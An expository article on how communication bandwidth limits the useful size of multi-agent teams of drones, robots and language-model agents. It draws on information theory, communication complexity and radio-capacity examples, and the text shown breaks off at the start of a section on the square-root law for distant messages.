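# Communication Bandwidth and the Size of Multi-Agent Teams

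## Agents, messages and what bandwidth means

A multi-agent team is a group of programs or robots, called agents, that work towards a common goal while each one observes only part of the situation and chooses its own actions. Examples include ten drones searching a stretch of sea and five copies of a language model looking for a bug in the same software. The agents have to coordinate, which means making their actions depend on one another in the way the task requires. For example, two drones should not search the same patch of water, and two programs should not overwrite each other's files. Most teams coordinate by sending messages. Bandwidth is the amount of message content that agents can send, carry or read in a given time or for a given cost. Each added agent adds messages as well as labour, so bandwidth may limit how many agents can usefully work together.

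### A team of drones and a team of language models

In *Proxifield*, Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated a search at sea. Crash survivors drift across a grid of squares, and drones fly over it as scouts or searchers to find and rescue them. The researchers ran teams of 5, 25 and 50 drones and enlarged the grid to match. When a drone searches a square and finds nobody, that information would save the other drones time, but they cannot see what it saw. This is called partial observability. Zhu, Dastani and Wang explain in *A Survey of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Communication* (2022) that agents can ease it by sharing their observations, intentions or past experience.

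Some agents learn their behaviour by reinforcement learning. A program starts with arbitrary behaviour, tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and adjusts itself to repeat rewarded behaviour more often. In *Decoupling Communication from Policy* (Canesse, Goupil and colleagues, 2026), every time step has two stages. Each agent first computes a message from what it has observed so far, then picks an action using its own observations and the messages it received. The message is a short list of numbers. No programmer decides what the numbers mean; the agents learn this during training, because messages that help the receivers raise the reward. In Traffic Junction, one of the paper's test tasks, cars follow fixed routes across an intersection and can only advance or wait. They cannot see each other, so they depend on messages to avoid collisions. During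 training, the learning algorithm can use all the agents' observations at once. After training, each agent has only its own observations and incoming messages, so a narrow channel starts to harm performance.

A language-model agent, by contrast, consists of a model that reads and writes text and software that carries out what the model writes. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey et al., 2026) describes the usual cycle: the agent receives a goal in words, drafts a plan, acts through tools, reads the outcome and plans again. The model handles text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. It can take into account only what is in its input, including messages from other agents, and the input has a maximum size, the context window W. The usable part may be smaller. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning gets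 worse as the input grows, and says the "effective" window is often well below W.

Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, the manual for a feature of the company's coding tool, describes a working example of such a team. One session leads, and each teammate has its own context window and a mailbox file where the others leave messages. In one suggested use, five teammates investigate rival explanations of why an app quits after a single message and try to disprove each other's theories. The system has no broadcast (one transmission that every agent in range receives), so an agent has to send a separate message to each recipient to reach everyone. Tambwekar and colleagues' drones also belong to this family, since a language model steers each of them.

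### Four limits that share one name

In its narrowest sense, bandwidth is the amount of data one agent's connection can pass per second. On a radio link, this rate is not constant. *Multi-Robot Decentralized Collaborative SLAM in Planetary Analogue Environments* (2026) reports that, on a field mission with three robots, the delay between each pair varied with the distance between them.

Robots in the same area often transmit on the same frequencies, though, so their messages compete for the capacity of a shared channel. Zhu and colleagues' survey lists "limited bandwidth" and "shared medium" as separate constraints. The low-cost swarm research robot in *HeRo 2.0* (2022) illustrates the difference. It exchanges about 24 kilobytes a second with a server, roughly 2.5% of what its own Wi-Fi module can handle. But the router that serves the whole swarm carries at most 150 megabits a second, and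 dividing that by each robot's traffic gives a ceiling of about 820 robots.

Even that is optimistic. In *A Critical Review of Communications in Multi-Robot Systems*, Gielis, Shankar and Prorok (2022) point out that Wi-Fi delivers a smaller share of its messages as more robots join. They add that many protocols never approach their rated bandwidth when robots talk directly to many others, because contention for the channel uses up airtime. Smaller hardware reaches its limit far sooner. According to *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* (2026), 20 miniature drones sharing mapping data use about 64 kilobits a second, enough to saturate their standard radios.

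The third limit is how much the receiver can read. For a language model, the hard limit is W. The fourth is a total budget of tokens or money, which can run out even when every cable is idle and every window is half empty. In *Cost-Effective Communication* (2025), language-model agents bid for the right to speak, under a fixed token budget for the team. They learned to shorten their messages or stay silent when the budget was small, and spoke more freely when it was a million tokens.

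*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which the reading limit was the only constraint on communication. Groups of three, five or seven small language models debated questions by passing text between programs, so there was no radio channel to crowd. Each model answered alone, then read the others' answers and could revise its own, and after three rounds a vote decided the result. Five of the models write out long reasoning, and the researchers ran these with context windows of 16,000 to 32,000 tokens. The growing transcript filled the windows and left no room for a reply. In seven-agent debates on three of the tasks, 93 to 100% of the answers from one of these five models were empty in the last round, and the scoring counted them as wrong. When the researchers reran the affected debates with windows of 131,000 tokens, the failure went away, and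 the same model's accuracy on one set of hard science questions rose from 24% to 82%.

Their rule for avoiding the trap is that the context window must hold agents × rounds × tokens per turn. Seven agents who each write 2,000 tokens a turn for three rounds need 42,000 tokens, which overflows the larger of the two original window sizes even on a faster network.

### Counting the traffic

If each of n agents sends one message to every other agent in a round, the round contains n × (n − 1) messages. Ten agents send 90 messages and a hundred send 9,900, so a team ten times as large sends 110 times as many.

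Message length multiplies this. Suppose 100 language-model agents each have 200 tokens, about 150 words, to tell all the others. Between them they write only 20,000 tokens. Each agent reads 99 × 200 = 19,800 tokens, and the team as a whole reads 1.98 million. What this costs depends on which of the four limits is in question, and on whether the agents can broadcast:

| Tokens in one round, 100 agents, 200 tokens each | Sent one by one | Broadcast |
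|---|---|---|
| Over one sender's link | 19,800 | 200 |
| Over a shared channel | 1.98 million | 20,000 |
| Into one reader's window | 19,800 | 19,800 |
| Charged to the budget for reading | 1.98 million | 1.98 million |

Broadcast relieves the sender and the channel and does nothing for the reader.

The figures in the last two rows get worse when agents keep the conversation. *MarkovSim* (2026) describes teams built as a group chat, in which a manager passes every message to every agent and all share one growing transcript. At the same rate of talk, the transcript of the hundred agents would reach 200,000 tokens after ten rounds. If every agent reread all of it after each round, the team would have read 110 million tokens. Ferreira and colleagues measured a mild form of this with three agents and three rounds. The debates generated about as many tokens as nine independent answers to the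 same question, but processed 3.4 times as many in total because the agents kept rereading each other's messages. Anthropic's manual describes token cost as linear in the number of teammates. That fits a team whose members mostly work alone, but would badly understate the cost of a team in which every agent talks to every other.

Real drones show the same growth. The swarm in *Visibility-Aware Cooperative Tracking with Decentralized LiDAR-Based Aerial Swarms* (2025) follows a moving target with laser scanners, and each drone sends its data separately to every teammate. As drones joined and dropped out during one flight, each sent an average of 21.57 kilobytes of map data a second in a team of two, 43.37 in a team of three and 59.95 in a team of four. The swarm's total was therefore 43, 130 and 240 kilobytes a second. Going from two drones to four raised the total 5.6 times, while the number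 of messages predicts a sixfold increase. Message length also varied. In a team of four, each drone sent 67.90 kilobytes a second in a dense forest and 39.76 when following a human runner, so the formula predicts the growth in traffic much better than the amount.

### Normalised bandwidth

Canesse and colleagues condense the sender's side of this count into one figure, the normalised bandwidth β. Let σ be the share of the team that each agent sends to, k the number of message rounds in a time step, and d the message length, counted in numbers. In one step an agent in a team of n sends d numbers, k times, to σ × n colleagues, which makes σ × n × k × d in all. Dividing by n gives the quantity that β bounds:

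σ × k × d ≤ β

With β = 8, every agent may send eight numbers to the whole team once, sixteen numbers to half the team once, or four numbers to the whole team in each of two rounds. A designer can therefore meet a tighter budget by using fewer links, fewer rounds or shorter messages. Canesse and colleagues used an architecture called SLIM, which shortens messages without reducing the agent's capacity for its own processing. They compared SLIM with rival methods at seven budgets from β = 1 to β = 64. One rival, in which every agent sends to every other, could not be tested at β = 1 because even single-number messages exceeded the budget.

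Because β is divided by n, it is fair for comparing methods at one team size but misleading for comparing team sizes. When agents send messages one by one, the whole team may transmit up to n² × β numbers a step. At β = 8, that is 800 numbers for ten agents and 80,000 for a hundred. A channel with room for 80,000 numbers a step would allow the ten agents β = 800. So a method that maintains its performance at β = 8 as the team grows from 10 to 100 has received a hundred times the physical capacity. Broadcast slows this growth because one transmission reaches all receivers, so total traffic is n × k × d, which grows only in proportion to the team. But under broadcast, a lower σ saves no airtime unless some agents send nothing.

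Canesse and colleagues also note that β leaves out packet headers, the number of bits per number, delay, routing, lost packets and contention for the channel. For short messages, headers alone can make a change in β a poor guide to the change in data sent. Eight numbers of 32 bits each take 32 bytes, and the usual internet headers (UDP over IPv4) add 28. Halving the message to four numbers halves β but cuts the data transmitted by only about a quarter.

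### The argument that bandwidth caps team size

The square in these counts supports a general argument with three premises:

1. Coordination requires messages.
2. The traffic a team requires grows with the number of agents.
3. The capacity to send, carry and read messages does not grow as fast.

Therefore, beyond some size, further agents do not help.

Sander and colleagues assert the first premise, that agents can neither cooperate nor coordinate their actions without communication. Gielis and colleagues describe an exception, robots that coordinate through traces left in their surroundings, much as ants do. If a trace counts as a message, the first premise still holds, but such a message takes no airtime, so the exception counts against the third premise instead.

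The second premise concerns how much communication a task needs, which is easy to confuse with the traffic produced when every agent messages every other. A task may need less than that, since a drone at the north end of the grid may seldom need information from the south end. *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra et al., 2025) derives bounds on the number of agents and the amount of communication that reasoning tasks need, and finds trade-offs between the two.

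Whether the third premise holds depends on the type of bandwidth. Adding a drone does not increase the capacity of the radio channel that the team shares. Adding a language-model agent also adds a context window, so the team's total reading capacity grows in proportion to its size, but the other agents' windows stay the same size. The token budget can grow as far as someone is willing to pay.

Teams also stop benefiting from new members for reasons other than bandwidth. Anthropic's manual recommends starting with three to five teammates and warns of diminishing returns, which it attributes to task management and conflicts between teammates as well as communication. It offers this as practical advice, without measurements. Bandwidth is the cap only where more of it would make further agents useful again. In the debates that overflowed their context windows, more bandwidth helped, but not enough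 to make debate better than a vote among an equal number of independent answers. Debate trailed the vote by 1.84 percentage points before the reruns and by 0.06 with wider windows, so the debating agents still did no better than agents that had not communicated.

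## How much a team must communicate to coordinate

Agents that can settle everything beforehand can coordinate without sending messages. *Coordination Capacity* (Cuff, Permuter and Cover, 2009) starts with three agents that cannot communicate but share a source of random numbers, such as a clock reading that each one feeds into the same random number generator. It shows that they can produce any joint pattern of action. Suppose three drones should each search a different one of three sectors, and nobody watching should be able to predict which drone goes where. Each drone carries the same list of the six possible arrangements, computes the same random number from the time, and uses that number to select an arrangement and find its own sector. The drones never choose the same sector, and they exchange no messages.

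A shared list of random numbers stops working once circumstances fix what some of the agents do, or, in the paper's phrase, once "nature" chooses an action. If a fault confines one drone to the eastern sector, the list doesn't help the other two, because its numbers carry no information about the fault. They have to learn about it from a message or by seeing the stranded drone themselves. A private observation has the same effect as a fixed action. If only one drone has seen that a square is empty, the others can't learn this from the list either.

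Premise 1 therefore holds only in a narrower form. Agents must communicate when their actions need to depend on facts that only some of them know. Roles, plans and rules for breaking ties use no bandwidth if the team agrees on them before it starts.

### The price of one private fact

For two agents, Cuff and colleagues prove exactly how much communication this takes. Let X be the action that nature assigns to the first agent, Y the action the second agent chooses, and R the number of bits per action that the first sends to the second. The pair can achieve a desired pattern of joint behaviour if and only if

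R ≥ I(X;Y)

The right-hand side is the mutual information of X and Y, the average number of bits by which learning one reduces the uncertainty about the other. A choice among k equally likely options carries log2 k bits of uncertainty. Mutual information is zero if the two actions are unrelated, and it equals the whole uncertainty about Y if X determines Y.

The paper's main example is task assignment. Chance hands the first agent one of k tasks (k counts tasks here, not message rounds), and the second agent must take a different one. Without knowing X, the second agent's task could be any of the k, which is log2 k bits of uncertainty. Given X, k − 1 possibilities remain, or log2(k − 1) bits. The difference is log2(k/(k − 1)), and it shrinks quickly as tasks are added:

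| Number of tasks k | Bits needed to avoid a clash | Bits needed to send the assignment itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.585 | 1.585 |
| 100 | 0.0145 | 6.644 |

With only two tasks, a second agent must know the first agent's task to avoid it. If there are a hundred, a random guess avoids it 99% of the time, so a message only needs to prevent collisions in the remaining 1% of cases. Sending the first agent's full assignment would use 458 times as many bits as needed.

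A message of 0.0145 bits makes sense only as an average over many assignments. Suppose the first agent knows its next 690 tasks, and the two agents have agreed in advance on a book of 8,192 numbered lists, each a random sequence of 690 tasks for the second agent. The chance that a given list avoids the first agent's task at every position is 0.99 to the power 690, or about 1 in 1,027, so the book almost certainly contains a list with no clashes. The first agent finds one and sends its number, which takes 13 bits, while sending all 690 assignments would take about 4,584 bits. This averages 0.019 bits per assignment, and longer blocks bring the average closer to the limit of 0.0145.

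However, the first agent must see its whole block of tasks before it sends anything. A drone that receives its task a moment before starting cannot do that, and even a 13-bit message would travel in a packet with 28 bytes of headers. Real teams will usually need to send far more than the law's minimum. They can still use the idea behind it by giving the second agent a default task and having the first send a message only when it is assigned that same task. With 100 tasks, the first agent then sends one message per 100 assignments on average. But the second agent does its default task unless it receives a message, so a lost message causes a clash.

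The law also assumes that only the long-run frequencies of the actions matter, which the paper calls empirical coordination. A team facing an opponent may need its choices to be truly random, so that no observer can find a pattern in them. This stronger requirement needs no extra communication if the team has enough shared randomness (6.63 bits per assignment for k = 100). Without shared randomness, the required communication for an even number of tasks rises to 2 − log2(k/(k − 1)) bits. For a hundred tasks that is 1.99 bits, nearly 140 times as much. Loading a shared random seed before take-off can therefore save a team much of this communication later.

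### One fact, many agents

With more agents, the topology (the pattern of who can send messages to whom) starts to matter. Suppose there are three tasks and three agents, and one agent's task is fixed by chance. In a chain, where the first agent sends a message to the second and the second sends one to the third, the minimum is 1.585 bits on the first link and 0.585 on the second, or 2.17 in total.

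In a star, the central agent sends a separate message to each of the others. Suppose there are three agents and the tasks are numbered 0, 1 and 2. The two outer agents take tasks 1 and 2 by default, and if the central agent has one of those tasks, it tells the agent with that default to switch to task 0. This takes 0.918 bits per message, or 1.84 in all. Cuff and colleagues found a slightly better scheme that needs 0.891 bits per message. The central agent first sends both agents a very rough hint about its own task, and they choose their defaults based on the hint. Cuff and colleagues could not show that this is the minimum for the star.

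The gap widens as the team grows. Suppose there are as many tasks as agents, and one agent's task is again fixed by chance. The total communication in a chain then grows in proportion to the team's size, at roughly 1.44 bits per agent, while the total in a star with default tasks grows only with the logarithm of the team's size. By these formulas, 100 agents need about 140 bits in a chain and 8 in a star, and 1,000 agents need about 1,436 and 11.4. Each link of a chain has to carry whatever all the agents further along will need, so the team sends the same information repeatedly. In a star, each agent receives only the information about its own task, which is nearly always that it should keep its default.

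In the star, a team ten times as large needs only 3.4 more bits, and the traffic per agent falls. This fits poorly with premise 2, under which required traffic grows with the number of agents. But the example has only one private fact, regardless of team size. In most teams, every new agent brings its own observations, and the required traffic depends on how many of those observations the other agents need and whether anyone can tell in advance which ones.

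### The lookup problem

Communication complexity, a branch of computer science, studies the minimum number of bits that agents must exchange to compute an answer from data divided among them. *Silo-Bench* (2026), a test suite for language-model teams, traces the field to Andrew Yao's 1979 work and sorts its own tasks into three levels by this measure.

In the lookup problem, one agent holds a table of K yes-or-no entries and another agent needs one of them. If the holder must speak first, without knowing which entry the other wants, it has to send about K bits. *Communication Complexity (for Algorithm Designers)* (2015) gives a counting argument for a related problem that also applies here. There are 2^K possible tables but only half as many messages of K − 1 bits, so if the holder always sends K − 1 bits, at least two different tables must produce the same message. When the receiver needs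 an entry on which those two tables differ, it gives the same answer for both and is wrong for one of them. Even if the receiver may make some errors, the required message still grows in proportion to K.

If the agent with the question speaks first, it can name the entry it needs in log2 K bits, where K is the number of entries in the table, and receive the answer in one more bit. For a table of 1,024 entries, the exchange takes 11 bits instead of 1,024.

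Asking first does not always save so much. In a related problem called disjointness, two agents each hold a list drawn from the same n items and want to know whether any item is on both lists. According to the same text, this takes on the order of n bits in the worst case, even if the agents can exchange any number of messages and accept occasional errors. Two drones checking whether they have searched any of the same squares therefore have no method that is guaranteed to take much less communication than sending a whole list. In the lookup problem, a short question identifies the one entry that matters, but here any of the n items could decide the answer.

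### What language-model agents leave out or misread

These limits assume that senders encode perfectly and receivers make no mistakes. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, measured how closely language-model agents approach the limits. They split the evidence for a yes-or-no question among two or three agents and had a final model, the reader, answer from the messages. They generated the cases from known probabilities, so they could calculate the best possible answer and trace each error to its cause. They distinguish three requirements: the message format must preserve what the reader needs (sufficiency), the sender must pick out the relevant facts (selection), and the reader must use them correctly (utilisation).

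Sufficiency matters for bandwidth because the obvious way to shorten a report is to send a conclusion instead of the evidence, and the conclusion can leave out information the recipient needs. Suppose one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Both types are equally likely, and the order and the delivery are independent. Each agent therefore estimates a 50% chance that the two match, whichever type it has seen. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these estimates, but if one sends a single bit naming its connector type, the other can tell whether the two match.

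Chu and Shen extended the example with capacities and temperature ratings and tested 60 combinations. Combining the agents' probability estimates with a Bayesian formula gave 44 correct answers, while forwarding the underlying specifications gave 60. All three models they tried produced the same two scores. Two of the models had reported their probabilities without error, so the loss came from sending probabilities instead of specifications.

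Estimates were enough in another task, where three agents each read a separate sensor that was right 70% of the time and had to judge whether a machine was faulty. The formula gave the exact joint probability for all 32 combinations of readings, because the sensors' errors were independent and each estimate therefore contained everything its agent had to contribute. In the connector task, a fact has meaning only in combination with the other agent's fact. The researchers also calculated how much accuracy teams should lose by sharing only estimates in nine intermediate cases, and the measured loss for the larger of two Qwen models closely matched the prediction. When a team's evidence has to be combined as in the connector task, sharing only confidence scores will be inadequate however much the models improve.

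An experiment on selection recast the lookup problem as a maintenance manual with 16 or 64 entries and allowed 64 tokens of messages per case. When the agent with the error code spoke first, both Qwen models answered all 100 cases correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the score fell to 74. Only seven entries fitted in the budget, and they included the right one in 29 cases. The receiving agent had to guess in the rest, and many guesses were right because there were only two possible answers. When the agent with the manual knew the code, both methods scored 100.

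A better encoding removed the advantage of asking. The figure of 74 came from a wordy format that labels each entry. Packing four entries into each hexadecimal digit brought even the 64-entry manual down to at most 33 tokens, including the error code. All 50 sampled cases were then correct without a question to the holder. The lower bound of K bits still holds, but at K = 64 it is smaller than the budget. Asking the holder helps only when the table is too large to send.

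At 1,024 entries the full table took 233 to 251 tokens, and the researchers raised the budget to 256 so that all of it arrived. The reader still got 3 of 25 cases wrong when allowed 4,096 tokens of reasoning before answering. With 32,768 tokens and the same prompt, it answered all 25 correctly. The reader received the full table both times, so the errors came from how it used the information, and a wider channel could not have fixed them.

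Asking first also scored 25 out of 25 on this table and delivered only 28 tokens of messages. But its three model calls used about 42,600 tokens of computation per case, while reading the whole table with the smaller reasoning allowance used about 5,100. The method that sends the fewest tokens over the link can therefore use the most tokens in total, so the right choice for a team depends on whether bandwidth or computation is its main constraint.

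Some failures of selection came from the agents and some from the rules they worked under. Gemma, a small model from Google, left the error code out of its opening message in 32 of 50 exchanges, so asking first scored 35 out of 50, compared with 37 for sending entries blindly. The reader answered correctly in all 16 cases where it received both the code and the right entry. In the connector task, a version where agents took turns contributing scored 53 out of 60 with the larger Qwen model and 50 with the smaller. The first speaker was advised to send at most two facts, although it had three relevant facts that would have taken only 19 of its 21 tokens.

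All these models are small, and frontier models would probably forget fewer questions and misread fewer tables. The tasks are also artificial, with few agents and tidy facts. But the need to separate causes of failure carries over to larger teams. Before blaming bandwidth, one has to check that the message format included the missing fact, that an agent sent it, and that the reader didn't already have it.

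### What extra agents gain from extra messages

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues let the number of agents grow. In their model, a team of n agents divides an input of L items equally, and each message is one token long. A broadcast counts as one message. They measure the number of messages and the depth, meaning the longest sequence of steps in which each must wait for the one before. Depth stands for the time the team takes. Their proofs concern a simplified form of the transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, and cover three kinds of task:

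| Task | Messages | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: find one entry that matches a query | Constant | Constant |
| State tracking: follow a series of changes to the end | Proportional to n | About L/n + log n |
| Multi-step lookup with h steps | Proportional to h | Proportional to h |

Recall is a version of the lookup problem in which every agent already knows the question. Each agent searches its own share of the text, and the one that finds the entry reports it to a manager, so the number of messages does not grow with the number of agents. Adding agents does not make the search faster, because a transformer can find a matching entry in one step however long its input is. It does let the team search more text than fits in one context window.

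State tracking includes working out a chess position from a list of moves. The simplest case is parity, which means deciding whether a string of digits contains an even or odd number of ones. Suppose four agents split the string 11100100, two digits each. Their shares contain an even, odd, odd and even number of ones. The first agent sends its result to the second, and the third sends its result to the fourth. The second and fourth each combine the result they receive with their own and get "odd". The second then sends its combined result to the fourth, which answers "even". Three messages are enough because a combined result is as short as each of the results that went into it.

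Extra agents do save time here. Ignoring constant factors, one agent takes 1,024 steps to process a string of 1,024 digits. A team of 32 takes 37 steps, 32 to read the shares and 5 to merge the results, and a team of 512 takes 11. Going to 1,024 agents saves no more time, because the extra round of merging takes as long as the reading step it replaces. The useful team size is therefore limited by the number of merging rounds, which more communication capacity per round would not reduce.

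In multi-step lookup, the agents hold separate facts and must answer a question such as "Who is the boss of George's friend?" One agent must find the friend and announce the name before another can look for the boss. If different agents hold the facts, each step needs a message, and adding agents cannot shorten the sequence. The number of messages does not depend on the size of the team, but every agent must read each announcement because any agent might hold the next fact.

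A general theorem connects the three. If a task needs only a constant number of messages, regardless of input length or team size, then a single agent with a large enough context window could solve it in a constant number of steps. So a team cannot become faster as it grows without sending more messages. Adding agents also cannot reduce total computation by more than a constant factor, because one agent could simulate all the others in turn.

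The comparison with agents that never talk supports the narrower version of premise 1. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues considered agents that each see the entire string and vote on its parity. If each agent can reason for only a number of steps proportional to log L, the number of voters must grow exponentially in some power of L. If the agents merge their results instead, L agents are enough at the same depth.

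Experiments with a Llama model of 70 billion parameters broadly followed the theory. On parity, merging beat voting, especially for long strings. In a test of finding one sentence in up to 100,000 words, a team that divided the text found it almost every time, while voting agents that each read everything sometimes missed it. On multi-step questions, the team that looked up one fact at a time generally did better than voting as the number of steps rose, although voting sometimes won at four steps, the fewest tested. Messages were longer than the theory assumed because the models repeated the question and explained the procedure, so teams that sent many messages took slightly longer than predicted.

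### Three ways the required traffic can grow

These results suggest sorting tasks by how much information each agent needs from the others as the team grows. In the most favourable case, each agent needs a fixed amount, usually from a few neighbours. In *MACRO-LLM*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated a line of vehicles, each steered by a language model that exchanges messages only with the vehicles directly ahead and behind. The messages include a running average and spread of the states of vehicles further away. As the line grew from 8 to 32 vehicles, each agent's load stayed between 34,000 and 37,000 tokens per step, and the vehicles kept their spacing about equally well. When the agents exchanged the vehicles' full states instead, the load rose from 41,000 to 72,000 tokens over the same range.

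Even when traffic per agent is constant, the team's total grows in proportion to its size, here from about 0.27 to 1.12 million tokens a step. Keeping traffic per agent constant also depends on the averages being good enough. Chen and colleagues show that the possible error grows with the variation among the vehicles being averaged, and they keep separate figures for vehicles ahead and behind to reduce that error. An average would not help if the vehicles needed to know which one far ahead had stopped.

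Other tasks, such as computing parity or an average, need one short summary from every agent. A team can compute an average by passing along a sum and a count. *Fundamentals of Large Sensor Networks* (2009) shows that such tasks differ considerably in how much traffic they need when sensors all hear one another and transmit one at a time. For an average, a median or a majority vote, traffic must grow in proportion to the number of sensors, because the answer can't be determined until a fixed fraction of them have reported. For a maximum, traffic need grow only with the logarithm of the number of sensors, since a sensor that has heard a reading of 100 degrees can stay silent unless its own is higher. Checking whether all n sensors agree that some condition holds takes an average of log2(n + 1) bits per check over a long series of checks, which is about 6.7 bits for 100 sensors and 10 for 1,000.

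In the third kind of task, a short summary is not enough. In *When Distributed Computation is Communication Expensive*, Woodruff and Zhang (2013) prove that many exact questions about data spread over many machines require little or no less communication than sending all the data to one place. One such question is how many different items the machines hold in total. In their example, 1,000 machines record addresses out of a billion possible ones. Even if only 1% of the addresses occur, an exact count takes on the order of a billion bits, while an estimate within 1% takes about 66 million.

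Duplicates cause the difficulty, because a machine has no record of which of its items others have already counted. If each item could appear on only one machine, each machine could send its own count and the counts could be added. Woodruff and Zhang find the same effect when machines count the connections of one point in a network. The traffic grows with the number of machines times the number of connections if several machines may hold the same connection, but only with the number of machines, apart from a logarithmic factor, if each connection is on one machine. Dividing the work without overlap can therefore turn a task that needs all the data into one that needs only a summary from each agent. Accepting an approximate answer can do the same.

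In those examples one machine needs everything. The traffic is heaviest if every agent does, as when each drone must keep a complete map of what all the others have seen. The following table compares the patterns for messages of 200 tokens, with the growth from 10 to 100 agents in each cell:

| What the task requires | Tokens read by the whole team | Most tokens read by one agent |
|---|---|---|
| A message from each direct neighbour in a line | 3,600 → 39,600 | 400 → 400 |
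| One summary from each agent, merged in pairs | 1,800 → 19,800 | 800 → 1,400 |
| One summary from each agent, all sent to one manager | 1,800 → 19,800 | 1,800 → 19,800 |
| Everything from every agent to every other | 18,000 → 1.98 million | 1,800 → 19,800 |

Total traffic grows with team size in every row, as premise 2 says, but the growth is proportional to team size in the first three rows and quadratic only in the last. In a few other tasks, such as recall with a known query, the number of messages stays the same, so premise 2 fails even for the total. For the load on a single agent, premise 2 fails when agents need only their neighbours and nearly fails when they merge summaries step by step. It holds for a manager who collects every summary, but because of the chosen topology. The task itself forces each agent's reading to grow in proportion to the team only when every agent needs everything.

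Many teams produce traffic of the last kind even though their task doesn't require it. In Ferreira and colleagues' debates, for example, every agent could already see the whole question, so the agents had no private facts to share. Even when the communication a task requires grows only in proportion to the size of the team, it can exhaust a shared capacity. The line of vehicles could grow to any length without overfilling their context windows, but if they all shared one radio channel, each additional vehicle would take up some of the channel's airtime.

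## What a shared radio channel can carry as agents are added

Suppose a radio channel can carry 1 megabit of message content a second, and each robot broadcasts its position and speed in an 800-bit message ten times a second. Each robot needs 8,000 bits a second, so the channel has room for 125 robots in range of one another. With a 126th, the team would have to send less often or lose messages. Premise 3, that capacity grows more slowly than traffic, holds here because adding robots doesn't increase the channel's capacity at all.

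The ceiling depends on how often the robots send, how long the messages are and whether one transmission reaches everyone:

| What each robot sends | Robots the channel can hold |
|---|---|
| 800 bits, ten times a second | 125 |
| 800 bits, once a second | 1,250 |
| 1,600 bits, ten times a second | 62 |
| 800 bits plus 224 bits of internet headers, ten times a second | 97 |
| 80 bits plus the same headers, ten times a second | 328 |
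| 800 bits, ten times a second, with a separate copy for each teammate | 11 |

Cutting each message's content to a tenth of its size raises the maximum number of agents only 3.4 times, because the headers stay the same size. Sending messages a tenth as often raises it tenfold.

The ceiling applies only to robots within range of one another, which may not be the whole team. Robots that are far enough apart can transmit on the same frequency at the same time, which engineers call spatial reuse. A transmission that reaches 100 metres covers about 31,400 square metres, and 125 robots fit into that area at one per 251 square metres, or about 4,000 per square kilometre. Halving the range to 50 metres allows four times the density, or about 15,900 robots per square kilometre. These counts are optimistic, because a signal too weak to read can still interfere with another. Halving the range also means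 that each robot can reach only its nearer teammates directly.

Confusing bits with bytes changes the calculated limit on team size by a factor of eight. If each robot sends 3 kilobytes (24,000 bits) a second, a network rated at 54 megabits a second can support at most 2,250 robots, and fewer if it runs below its rated speed. Dividing 54 million by 3,000 instead of 24,000 would wrongly give 18,000.

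### Limits measured in small swarms

*Crazyswarm*, by Preiss, Hönig and colleagues, describes a swarm of 27-gram quadcopters that fly in a room with 24 tracking cameras. A computer works out each drone's position from the camera images and broadcasts it over three radios on separate channels. The delay grew linearly with the number of drones, and the largest part of it came from the camera system. *Autonomous Navigation at the Nano-Scale* instead reports that the delay reached 26 milliseconds with 49 drones "due to radio bandwidth saturation". Given the original paper's explanation, these figures don't show that swarms reach the radio limit early.

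By the paper's numbers, the radios also had plenty of spare capacity. Each 32-byte packet holds two position updates, and each drone gets an update every 10 milliseconds. If the 49 drones are divided evenly among the radios, the busiest radio serves 17 of them and sends nine packets every 10 milliseconds, or about 230 kilobits a second. That is 12% of the radio's top rate of 2 megabits a second, before counting the gaps and headers between packets. The researchers kept the load low by storing each drone's flight plan on board, so each drone needed only corrections from the ground. Drones flew slightly less accurately in larger formations, which the researchers attribute to the drones disturbing each other's air.

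The experiment also provides little evidence about drones that must communicate with one another, because during flight data went only from the computer to the drones. Splitting the drones among three channels therefore did no harm. *CrazyChoir* (2023), a software package for the same type of drone, also allows several radios and offers a choice of 125 channels. Extra channels raise the total capacity, but a drone listening on one channel misses what its teammates send on the others.

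The review's other figure, mentioned earlier, is that 20 drones sharing map data saturate their radios at about 64 kilobits a second. In the review, that is the total for the whole swarm, which is only 3% of a 2-megabit channel. Saturation would be plausible if each drone used 64 kilobits a second, for a total of 1.28 megabits. As it stands, the figure is poor evidence for a ceiling of 20 drones. Niculescu, Polonelli and colleagues (2024), in *Ultra-Lightweight Collaborative Mapping for Robot Swarms*, put shared mapping on 46-gram drones and say their method can coordinate hundreds of agents.

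Ground robots give clearer evidence that messages get lost as a team grows. Siemensma and Haghighat (2024), in *Optimization of Collective Bayesian Decision-Making in a Swarm of Miniaturized Vibration-Sensing Robots*, put robots about 3 centimetres long on a steel surface of 25 tiles and had them decide whether most of the tiles were vibrating. Each robot drove around at random, tested the tile beneath it every 3.8 seconds and broadcast the result to all the others. As the team grew from five robots to ten, the share of lost packets rose roughly linearly from 0 to 7.5%.

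The channel was probably not full. Ten robots together made fewer than three observations a second. Even if every message had been the maximum 144 bytes, sending each one once would have taken about 3 kilobits a second. Siemensma and Haghighat blame the networking software, which arranged the robots in a hierarchy and made some of them relay messages for others. The robots' simple hardware also could not listen continuously while doing other work, such as sensing.

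Packet loss also did not explain why larger teams failed to become more accurate, since the same thing happened in the researchers' simulation, which had no packet loss. Robots on a crowded surface spent more time avoiding each other and moved less between tests, so they kept sampling nearby spots. Larger teams did decide faster. Packet loss mattered mainly for the choice of what to send. In the real swarm, robots finished sooner when they broadcast their final decision after reaching it than when they kept broadcasting observations. The simulation had not shown this advantage. Lost messages had left the real robots with different beliefs, and a robot that had decided could sway the others by broadcasting its decision.

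### The square-root law for distant messages

Each of these swarms fitted into one room. Over a larger area, spatial reuse lets many robots transmit at once, but other robots have to relay a message to a distant teammate. Gupta and Kumar worked out the consequences for a general radio network. Their model, as Özgür, Lévêque and Tse describe it in *Hierarchical Cooperation Achieves Optimal Capacity Scaling in Ad Hoc Networks*, has n radios at random positions on a disc, each sending at the same rate to a randomly chosen partner. Every receiver treats all signals except the one it is decoding as noise.

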